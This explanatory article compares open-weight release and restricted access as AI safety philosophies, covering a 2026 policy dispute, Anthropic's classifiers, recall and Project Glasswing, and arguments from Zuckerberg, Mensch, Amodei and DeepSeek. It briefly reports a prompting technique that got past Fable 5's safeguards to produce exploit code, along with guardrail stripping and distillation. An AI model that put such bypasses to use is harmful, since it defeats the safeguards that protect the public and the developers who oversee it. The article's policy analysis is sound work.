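# Open Release and Restricted Access as Rival Safety Philosophies among AI Developers

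## What are open release and restricted access, and in what sense are they safety cultures?

Open release and restricted access are two ways for AI developers to let other people use their models. In open release, a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. In restricted access, the developer keeps the weights private and controls who may use the model and for what. Companies on both sides say their approach is safer. They disagree partly because of money and national rivalry, but also because one side believes safety comes from many people being able to examine a model, while the other believes it comes from someone being able to control it.

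### The dispute of July 2026

These beliefs came into public conflict after the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. In Froman's interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, called Kimi K3 the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one.

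Four days after the launch, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that Washington might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared the plans would hurt innovation blocked both. The new options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder summarised in *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

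On Friday 24 July a group of companies and organisations answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia published with 25 signatories. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in a first post on X. The signatories were:

- the hardware makers Nvidia and Dell Technologies;
- the model developers Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs and Reflection;
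- the software and services companies Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, CrowdStrike, ServiceNow, Box, Telnyx, Perplexity and Replit;
- Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, and Arena, which ranks models;
- the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, both known for open-source software;
- the investors Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator;
- the American Innovators Network, an advocacy group, and Mariana Minerals, a mining company.

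Google and OpenAI signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list on Microsoft's page also included Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models closed, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position on 27 July, the day Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.

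The administration backed off for the time being. A federal framework for testing models before release followed in August, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that it explicitly exempts open models once a developer has released them. By mid-October, Washington had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for copying American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Lobbying continued, and on 2 December *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported a new appeal to lawmakers from the Business Software Alliance.

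### What a download allows that an API does not

Weights are a large but ordinary computer file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on a single consumer hard drive. Running the model takes far more hardware, so a free download doesn't mean everyone can run it at home.

People use most closed models through an app or an application programming interface (API). The user's program sends a request to the developer's servers, which return an answer, and the weights stay on those servers. The developer can log each request, filter requests and answers, limit how many requests a user can make, and close the user's account. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the training happens on the developer's machines and under its rules.

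Once people download a model, they can use it without going through the developer. They can run it on a machine with no internet connection, study its internal workings, retrain it on any material and share copies. Solaiman (2023) argues in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that downloadable models allow more robust research but also make it easier for users to weaken or switch off safety controls such as content filters.

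Developers have more than these two options. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, sorted generative models made public between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know that the model exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More at each step, as the developer studies the risks in between | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
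| Hosted | Enter prompts through the developer's own interface | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Query the model from their own programs, sometimes fine-tune it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and change the weights, though other parts may stay private | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Get everything, including training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

The terms "open-weight" and "closed" divide this scale between API access and downloadable weights. A model counts as open-weight once anyone can download its weights, even if the training data stays secret. The July signatories used the term the same way. Staged release fits the scale less well because it describes a series of steps more than a final level of access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, smallest first, and ended with a model that anyone can download.

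A developer can also vet its users at several of these levels. Trusted access programmes, for example, give vetted users capabilities that the public does not get. Vetting works tolerably for a hosted model, since the developer can revoke access later. Solaiman considered it unreliable for a downloadable model, because one approved recipient can pass the file to anyone. Licences are also unreliable for downloaded models. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. A court might enforce such a term against a large company, but if someone broke a licence while running the model in private, the developer would first have to discover the violation.

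### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that restricts access to a model can still release its weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already released. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, even if Beijing or Washington ordered it to, because taking down its own page would not remove the copies that others already have.

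The July letter conceded that weights, once out, "are beyond the original developer's control", and Amodei made the same point from the other side. The two sides disagree about how important this is.

A developer unsure whether a model is dangerous has good reason to keep it closed, provided it stays closed. The developer can test it for another month and publish if the results are reassuring, whereas one that publishes first and learns of the danger afterwards can only warn people. But closed models can leak. Stability AI meant to open its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, beginning with a hosted version, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Capabilities can also spread without the weights through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of having distilled Anthropic's Fable.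 If he was right, Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have kept the capabilities it gained from Fable even if Fable had been switched off.

A developer's power to recall a model is also a risk for its customers. The June shutdown cut off every Anthropic customer using those two models, including Americans, though the directive concerned foreigners. A hospital or bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't face this risk, because the developer can't recall it. That permanence worries one developer, but it is a large part of the product's value to another developer's customers.

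### Two senses of "safety culture"

Open release and restricted access can be called cultures because their supporters differ in what they count as a danger and what they count as protection. The phrase "safety culture" could be confusing, though, because it already has an older and narrower use.

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced it in a 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident and defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known to specialists as INSAG-4. Under that definition, an organisation has a safety culture when the characteristics and attitudes of the organisation and its staff ensure that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". By "overriding", the group meant that safety comes before production and project schedules if they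 conflict. The group also expected everyone in the industry to say they already met its requirements. It reasoned that attitudes are intangible but produce tangible signs, which an assessor should use to test the underlying attitudes.

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein offered a way to think about what lies beneath. Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divided any culture into three levels:

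1. *Artefacts* are whatever an outsider can see and hear, such as products, procedures, organisation charts and published lists of values. They are easy to observe and hard to interpret. Egyptians and Mayans both built pyramids, Schein pointed out, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones served as temples too.
2. *Espoused beliefs and values* are what members say they believe. These may guide conduct, or they may be aspirations or rationalisations. Hewlett-Packard espoused teamwork, while engineers in its computer division found that they had to compete to get ahead.
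3. *Basic underlying assumptions* are beliefs that members no longer think to question. They begin as somebody's proposal. If the proposal works, and keeps working, the group forgets that it was ever open to debate.

Among AI developers, artefacts include download pages, banned accounts and open letters. "Openness makes AI safer" is an espoused value. An assumption would be a belief that staff hardly think to argue for, perhaps that somebody must always be able to switch a model off, or that nobody should trust a safeguard outsiders cannot inspect.

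In the nuclear sense, safety culture is a matter of degree, and more is better. Applied to open and closed developers, the phrase refers to rival beliefs about what makes a release safe. Two developers could give safety the same priority and still make opposite decisions about the same model. Safety research has room for this second sense. *What is safety culture?*, by the British rail safety body RSSB, notes that no universal definition exists and lists Nick Pidgeon's 1998 definition of a safety culture as a shared understanding through which people make sense of the world's hazards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on AI, adds that culture influences which safety actions seem available and legitimate to people but does not itself carry them out. For example, withdrawing a model from the market is a natural safety measure for a company that hosts it, but hardly an option for a company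 whose models run on other people's machines.

In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, a paper for an IAEA meeting, Schein (2014) doubted that a whole organisation can share one set of assumptions about safety, because executives, engineers and operators each bring their own. "Anthropic's culture" and "Meta's culture" are therefore simplifications, and a company's public letters mostly show what its executives espouse.

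### When a philosophy counts as a culture

The views executives espouse about release usually match their companies' commercial interests. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes the interests behind the July letter. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run. Replit builds its service on other companies' models and gains when they get cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models that only they hold. This doesn't show that anyone is insincere, but an ordinary release decision reveals little about what a company believes, because its commercial interests would have led to the same decision.

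A philosophy counts as a safety culture if it shapes a developer's decisions even when this goes against the developer's interests. This test adapts INSAG-4's demand that safety override production when the two conflict. A developer that believes in openness would pass by publishing weights it could have sold access to, and one that believes in restriction would pass by holding back a model that customers were ready to pay for. The June shutdown does not count, although it must have been costly, because Anthropic acted on a government directive. The test can miss sincere beliefs that happen never to conflict with a developer's interests, and a developer can pass it with an apparent sacrifice that is really an investment in its reputation.

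By this measure, the signatures of July 2026 are weak evidence. The signatories asked policymakers for computing power, shared datasets and no premature restrictions, but did not commit to publishing any models. Google and OpenAI could sign and still keep their best models closed. Anthropic's refusal did hurt the company, since its unusual positions had strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners shortly before a planned stock market listing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But the same article described Anthropic as defending the business model that all three closed companies depend on, so its beliefs are also hard to separate from its interests.

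The list of signatories also shows that companies do not divide neatly between the two philosophies. According to the New York Times report, OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals before it signed a letter against restricting open models, and it told the paper that open and closed models both have a role. Amodei, who would not sign, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposed banning them. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that OpenAI offers some open models alongside the closed ones that bring in most of its money. Such a company's beliefs about openness have to be inferred from its decisions on particular models.

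## Why do open-weight developers say openness makes AI safer?

Open-weight developers make four different safety arguments, often in the same paragraph. They say that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect, that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, that a few closed providers are single points of failure, and that concentrated control over AI is itself the main danger. Each argument has its own premises, so a reader can accept one without the others.

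### The case in 2023

In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier*, published when it released its first model in September 2023, the French developer Mistral AI called open models "precious safeguards" against misuse. It argued that public institutions and companies could audit them for flaws and use them to detect misinformation.

A month later, Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated an open letter, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, to coincide with the British government's AI safety summit. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch, Yann LeCun of Meta and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The signatories accepted that people could abuse openly available models, but pointed out that people abuse proprietary technology too. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, calling openness "an antidote, not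 a poison", and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

The signatories admitted they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. Someone could therefore sign the statement and still oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models.

### Outsiders can find flaws

The scrutiny argument assumes that developers miss flaws in their own models, or have reasons to keep quiet about them. It also assumes that outsiders need the weights to find some of these flaws, and that somebody will then fix what they find. The signatories of Nvidia's July 2026 letter applied the argument to closed models, which they said can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

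The best support comes from *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia held in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part, and the co-authors include staff of Mistral, Meta, Hugging Face and Google DeepMind. One of their examples is Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for studying Google's open-weight model Gemma 2. These are extra networks that break the model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. A researcher who can only send prompts to an API cannot see that activity. Another example concerns content filters. An evaluator needs a filter's probability scores to measure how well it separates harmful text from harmless text at every possible threshold, but some commercial APIs return only a verdict.

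A closed developer could supply those scores, or let chosen researchers study the weights on its own machines. The argument for public weights therefore also depends on the premise that closed developers will give their critics too little access or pick friendly critics. That may well be true, but it is a claim about whether closed developers can be trusted.

François and colleagues also argue that safety depends at least as much on the whole system, including the filters and monitoring around the model, as on the model itself. Most closed models come with some of these safeguards when used through an API. A company building on an open model has to find its own, and the available tools often duplicate each other or don't work together. Open developers have been filling this gap with tools such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight safety classifier that Mistral AI introduced in August 2026.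 These tools help companies that want their products to be safe, but an attacker will leave them out.

### Defenders need what attackers have

The defence argument is mostly about cybersecurity. Attackers use advanced AI whether or not anyone approves, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. This is the main answer in Nvidia's letter to the risk of releasing weights that nobody can recall.

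Open release has a precedent in cybersecurity, where specialists have long published tools that attackers can also use. Officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, quoted by François and colleagues, wrote in 2024 that the security community generally thinks publishing them helps defenders more than it hurts them, partly because many attackers get hold of the tools anyway. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, Mensch made a similar claim about AI models to a French commission of inquiry. He said that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. If so, restricting Mythos does little to stop attackers from finding them.

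In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg took the argument furthest. He imagined that only one person had a cybersecurity "superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human capacity, and could use it to break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argued, all systems would become more secure than they are today, because the AI would harden and update them. As a small current example, he mentioned that Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident.

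The thought experiment compares one owner with universal access. It leaves out closed developers' approach of selling strong models to many defenders while trying to refuse attackers. Its case for broad access also doesn't require published weights. Zuckerberg plans to reach billions of people through agents that Meta provides, including free versions, and a hosted agent could help a hospital's security team as well as a downloaded model could.

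According to Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, companies can build their defences on an open-weight model without fearing that someone will suddenly withdraw it (Ortiz, 2026, *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*). Open weights also help defenders whom closed providers turn away and those who cannot send their code to another company.

Timing also matters, because defenders have to repair a system before attackers reach it. In his Meta essay, Zuckerberg proposed that developers give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that engineers can start hardening critical infrastructure early. He didn't want this to meaningfully delay public access, but he evidently agreed with closed developers that defenders benefit from a head start.

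### No single provider can fail for everyone

If most of the economy rents closed models from three or four providers, one breach or government order affects many customers at once. The June shutdown of two Anthropic models was a recent example when Nvidia's letter was signed. Copies of an open-weight model run on separate machines under separate owners, so no single event is likely to stop them all.

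Mensch told WIRED that AI is like electricity, in that customers want several sources of supply "so that nobody can turn you off". This independence has become central to his company's pitch. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) is about giving companies and countries control over their models, where they run and the computing capacity behind them, whereas the 2023 statement had also promised protection against misuse. Customers can also be surprised when a provider updates a model and its behaviour changes. François and colleagues count protection against such surprises among the benefits of openness.

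All this protects customers from losing a model they rely on, but it doesn't protect anyone from what the model can do. Customers who use the same model also still share its weaknesses. If half the banks in a country run the same open-weight model, an attacker who finds a prompt that hijacks it can use that prompt against all of them. The provider of a closed model could block the prompt for every customer at once, while each bank with its own copy would have to install a fix itself. Customers are better protected if they run different open models, but open release doesn't ensure that they will.

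### Concentrated control is the main danger

Zuckerberg based his Meta essay on a political argument. He wrote that no single AI could be benevolent to everyone because people's values conflict. In his view, societies have stayed safe because people and institutions with competing interests check each other. Anyone who alone controlled a far superior AI would escape those checks, so he concluded that the safest course is to distribute AI as widely as possible.

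He illustrated this with the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, courts would reach fairer results than they do now, when one side often has more skill and money.

Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning to the fear that people might lose control of AI. He wanted several developers to build models with different values, and many agents, each aligned with its own user's goals, to compete and keep each other in check. On this view, the most dangerous thing a developer can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself, whatever safety reasons it gives.

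Mensch makes a more commercial version of the argument. He told a Paris conference that unless open source wins, a few companies will become "state-like" and make sure nobody can compete. WIRED called the argument self-serving but effective. *Solidifier des monopoles* (franceinfo, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to stop competitors from catching up, and *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' negligence. Even if he is right about their motives, the models could still be dangerous to publish.

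A balance of power also takes more than equal access to a model. If two litigants have the same AI lawyer but one can pay for a thousand times more computing, the contest is still unequal. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg discussed an extreme case in which an AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of power, and could then outweigh everyone else with a fraction of the world's computers. He hoped for two remedies, neither of which involves publishing weights. Several developers would reach this stage at about the same time, and companies committed to his philosophy would build enough computing capacity to keep most of it working on people's own goals.

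Zuckerberg also wanted police and armed forces to stay stronger than criminals, but he didn't want individuals to become weak in relation to the state. He called this a constant tension in democracy. Giving everyone the same model doesn't resolve that tension, because his answer to crime depends on the authorities having more computing power and sometimes better models.

### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

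Open-weight developers often compare their models with open-source software. Nvidia's letter begins with the programmers who published their code in the 1980s, and notes that such software now supports most of the internet. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg argued that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can find vulnerabilities, harden the systems and easily upgrade to the latest version, but model weights differ from code at each of these steps.

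Access to a model's weights helps researchers, but much less than source code helps a programmer. Nobody can read the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3 the way a programmer reads code to find the line that causes a fault. Researchers mostly test how a model behaves, which they can also do through an API, or study its internals with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which give a partial picture.

Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A software patch changes a few lines of code, which other programmers can review. To correct a model, someone has to train it further, which can alter unrelated behaviour, or put a filter around it. Outsiders usually can't rebuild the model from scratch either, because many open-weight developers keep the training data private.

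The biggest difference is who wants the upgrade. A flaw in a web server endangers the person who runs it, so that person has a strong reason to install the patch. A model that will help with a cyberattack endangers other people, and an attacker who has downloaded it will keep the old version, which the developer cannot update. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, a submission by the Brussels think tank CFG, warns against applying open-source policy arguments to advanced AI models for related reasons. It notes that thousands of versions stripped of their guardrails already circulate.

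The scrutiny argument holds only partly under this comparison. Research on open weights can improve later models, and it protects companies that want to run a safe system, but it cannot make an already published model safer in the hands of someone who wants it to be dangerous. Zuckerberg's version of the defence argument has a similar limit. Defenders can use AI to patch ordinary software, where upgrades do work, but that is no reason to expect the same success against threats that a software update cannot fix. The argument about single points of failure hardly depends on the comparison, because a downloaded model keeps running when its developer disappears. The argument about power hardly depends on it either, because its premises concern politics and computing capacity.

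### Attack and defence in biology

Dario Amodei agreed with much of the July letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. In his reply for Anthropic, he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. A defender with an equally good model could perhaps design a vaccine as fast as the attacker designed the virus, but it would still have to be tested, manufactured and given to millions of people.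 In cybersecurity, the defender's remedy is itself software, which a company can install the same day. Zuckerberg's lawyer example has the same limit, because two equal lawyers offset each other only when a judge hears both before deciding, whereas a virus can spread before the defence is ready.

Later in the Meta essay, Zuckerberg addressed the worry about biological attacks and called for humility, because few precedents show how likely they are. He argued that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He wanted developers to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, and governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expected to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wanted regulators to approve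 new treatments faster. He said the strategy should change if harmful cases began to appear.

The historical record is only limited reassurance because it comes from a time when few people had the necessary skill, and Amodei worries that AI will supply it. Chemical compounds also don't reproduce, so even a bad chemical attack doesn't keep spreading as a pandemic does. A change of strategy would come too late for weights that developers had already published, and the first harmful case could be very large.

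His proposal to control materials is more promising. An attacker with excellent instructions still needs equipment and ingredients, so a government that can deny access to them has a defence that doesn't depend on keeping models secret. Amodei thinks widely available materials may be enough to make a pandemic virus. The two men therefore disagree partly about whether making one requires anything that suppliers can effectively control. Biologists could investigate this, but neither man gives evidence. Amodei asked for rigorous testing of models before release, which would show how much a model helps an attacker but not whether controlling materials would work.

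### DeepSeek gives other reasons

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind some of the best-known open-weight models, has not relied on any of the four arguments in his main statements. In a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that keeping a model closed brings only a temporary lead because others catch up, so the company's lasting advantage is its team. He said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, and that publishing earns respect and gives researchers the satisfaction of seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He also wanted China to have a strong technical community of its own. ChinaTalk's introduction notes that DeepSeek's mission statement is about curiosity and does not mention safety.

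DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng spoke to investors for four hours in 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which relies on leaked minutes, the possible dangers of artificial general intelligence never came up. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a selection of answers from a recording Liang has not confirmed, doesn't mention them either. Liang did discuss money at the meeting. DeepSeek earns nothing when companies run its models on their own machines, but businesses also pay to use the models through its API.

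Victor Chen, speaking for DeepSeek at a 2025 conference in Wuzhen, predicted that AI may replace most jobs within ten to twenty years and shake the social order, according to Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*. He said that technology companies should by then act as guardians of humanity. For the next few years, he wanted them to make AI cheap and accessible so that people can learn to use it. He did not claim that publishing weights would reduce the later danger. The transcript also attributes to Chen a remark against concentrating AI in a few companies, but it appears in the middle of a speech by the game developer Feng Ji and is probably Feng's.

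### Some open models, or the most capable ones?

Much of the case for openness applies to models that hardly anyone wants to restrict. Nvidia's letter recommended efficient, specialised models for most work and frontier models only for "genuine frontier problems". Amodei's reply for Anthropic is compatible with that, since he objects only to dangerous capabilities. It is harder to say whether the four arguments also justify publishing the most capable models.

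The argument about scrutiny only sometimes requires the strongest models to be open. Researchers can develop their methods on modest models, as they did with Gemma 2, but they cannot use those models to find flaws that appear only in stronger ones. The argument about single points of failure depends even less on opening the strongest models. A hospital that loses its usual model needs a substitute good enough to keep the hospital running, but rarely needs the best model.

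Whether open release helps defenders depends on what attackers already have. If criminals can steal the best closed models or bypass their safeguards, defenders may need open models of the same strength. But if closed developers mostly keep criminals out, the best model criminals can use is an open one, which defenders can download too. Publishing a stronger model would then improve both sides' tools.

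The balance-of-power argument requires the most openness, since a second-rate AI lawyer does not balance a superintelligent one. Yet in the Meta essay Zuckerberg promised only to resume releasing "some open source models soon". He expected most people to get their AI from Meta as a service, with a private mode in which even Meta could not read their information. Those users would have a powerful agent that Meta could still switch off. Liang offered no safety argument but went further on release. He told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

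## Why do closed developers treat restricted access as a safeguard?

Closed developers restrict access partly because an attacker who has downloaded a dangerous model will not install a safer update. This problem limits the comparison between open models and open-source software. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the attacker has no old version to keep, and the developer can change the rules before the next request.

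### From a single request to a recall

Fable 5, which Anthropic launched for general use on 9 June 2026, combines several controls. Anthropic trained the model to decline some dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse and stop the model from responding. The classifiers cover requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and apparent attempts at distillation. When they block a response, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered this switch.

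Anthropic wants its cybersecurity classifiers to block requests such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, and to allow everyday work such as debugging and installing patches. Many requests fall in between, which makes it hard to decide what to block. Fable 5 refuses to develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of a software flaw, although professional testers write them as part of their job. It allows many lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but blocks a large share of them as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin wider than for earlier models to let fewer harmful requests through, accepting more false alarms.

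A hired security tester and a criminal can type the same request. They differ, as Anthropic acknowledges, in who they are and whether the system's owner has given permission, and a classifier cannot determine either from the text. Developers therefore check identities. Once a developer has seen a passport or a company's registration, it can loosen the filters for that account and leave them in place for everyone else.

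Some attacks also look harmless when each request is viewed separately. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models (Mythos, Fable and later models of similar capability) for 30 days by default. It searches this traffic for new bypass techniques and attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee views it. If the developer finds abuse, it can close the account. A banned user may try to open another, which is harder where the developer asks for documents.

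In June 2026, Anthropic had to both withdraw and repair a model. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompting technique that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company announced the shutdown the same day. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the repair in place for every user. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

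Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that one narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model, since no developer can prevent every bypass. In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If so, the recall succeeded in removing the model but did little for security, because the same capability was still available elsewhere.

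Publishing the weights affects each control differently.

| Control | While the weights stay private | Once anyone can download them |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Apply to every user | Remain in the file, but users can try to train them away |
| Screening of requests and answers | Covers all traffic | Happens only if whoever runs the model adds it |
| Monitoring | Can reveal patterns over many requests | Does not reach private copies |
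| Identity checks | Come before access | Do not apply to someone with a copy |
| Bans | End the user's access | Do not affect a copy |
| Repair | Reaches everyone at once | Reaches those who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | Can end all use within hours | Ends only new downloads from the developer |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can still screen its customers' requests and ban customers, and DeepSeek could do this with the businesses that use its API. But a customer who dislikes these controls can avoid most of them by downloading the model and running it elsewhere.

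### From GPT-2 to Amodei's post

OpenAI tried an early form of restriction with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019, the company said in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model because of concerns about malicious use, and released a much smaller one. In May it began calling the plan a "staged release". MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI released a version 8% of the full size, then one about a quarter of the size, while selected research institutions studied the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explained that the pauses gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits before releasing the next size.

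In its six-month update, OpenAI said that misuse of the latest version, or a finding by one of its partners, could still change its plan to release the full model. It later reported finding no malicious use of the versions already out, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and it released the full model. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model by then. Staged release gave OpenAI some months to study the model, but no lasting control.

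By 2023 the argument for restricted access had shifted from the timing of release to permanent control over the model. Dario Amodei told a Senate hearing that July that the scaling of open-source models was heading down "a very dangerous path". He said that once a developer releases a model without controls, "it is entirely out of your hands", as quoted by Senator Blumenthal's office.

Amodei's July 2026 post for Anthropic describes two dangers. The greater one, in Amodei's view, is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than the United States and uses them for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the worst case may be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army. The second danger is that people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves have serious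 alignment problems. Amodei thinks open weights may be riskier in this second case, because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use.

Even so, Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category, and says that Anthropic has never advocated one. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The post asks for three other measures:

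- *Chip controls.* The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- *Action against large-scale distillation.* Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones despite the shortage of chips, and wants policies that deter it.
- *Mandatory testing.* All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and says that the testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

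Amodei's tone has softened since 2023. The post says that testing should settle whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it, and it mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer. But Anthropic's June statement said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. That power would let a government stop the release of a particular set of weights without banning open models.

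### Project Glasswing and the two versions of one model

Screening everyone's requests can block defenders from using the skills they need. Closed developers address this with trusted access, and Anthropic began its largest attempt, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could, it said, find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to 100 million dollars in usage credits.

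The aim was to let defenders repair important software before other developers had comparable models. One flaw that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it, and the maintainers fixed it. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in the project, supported the restriction in a post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation were also partners, and all four signed the July letter for open weights three months later, so they evidently saw no contradiction between defending open models and using a restricted one.

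By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also admitted that the bottleneck for defenders was now verifying, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. A head start therefore helps only to the extent that defenders finish repairs before rivals catch up.

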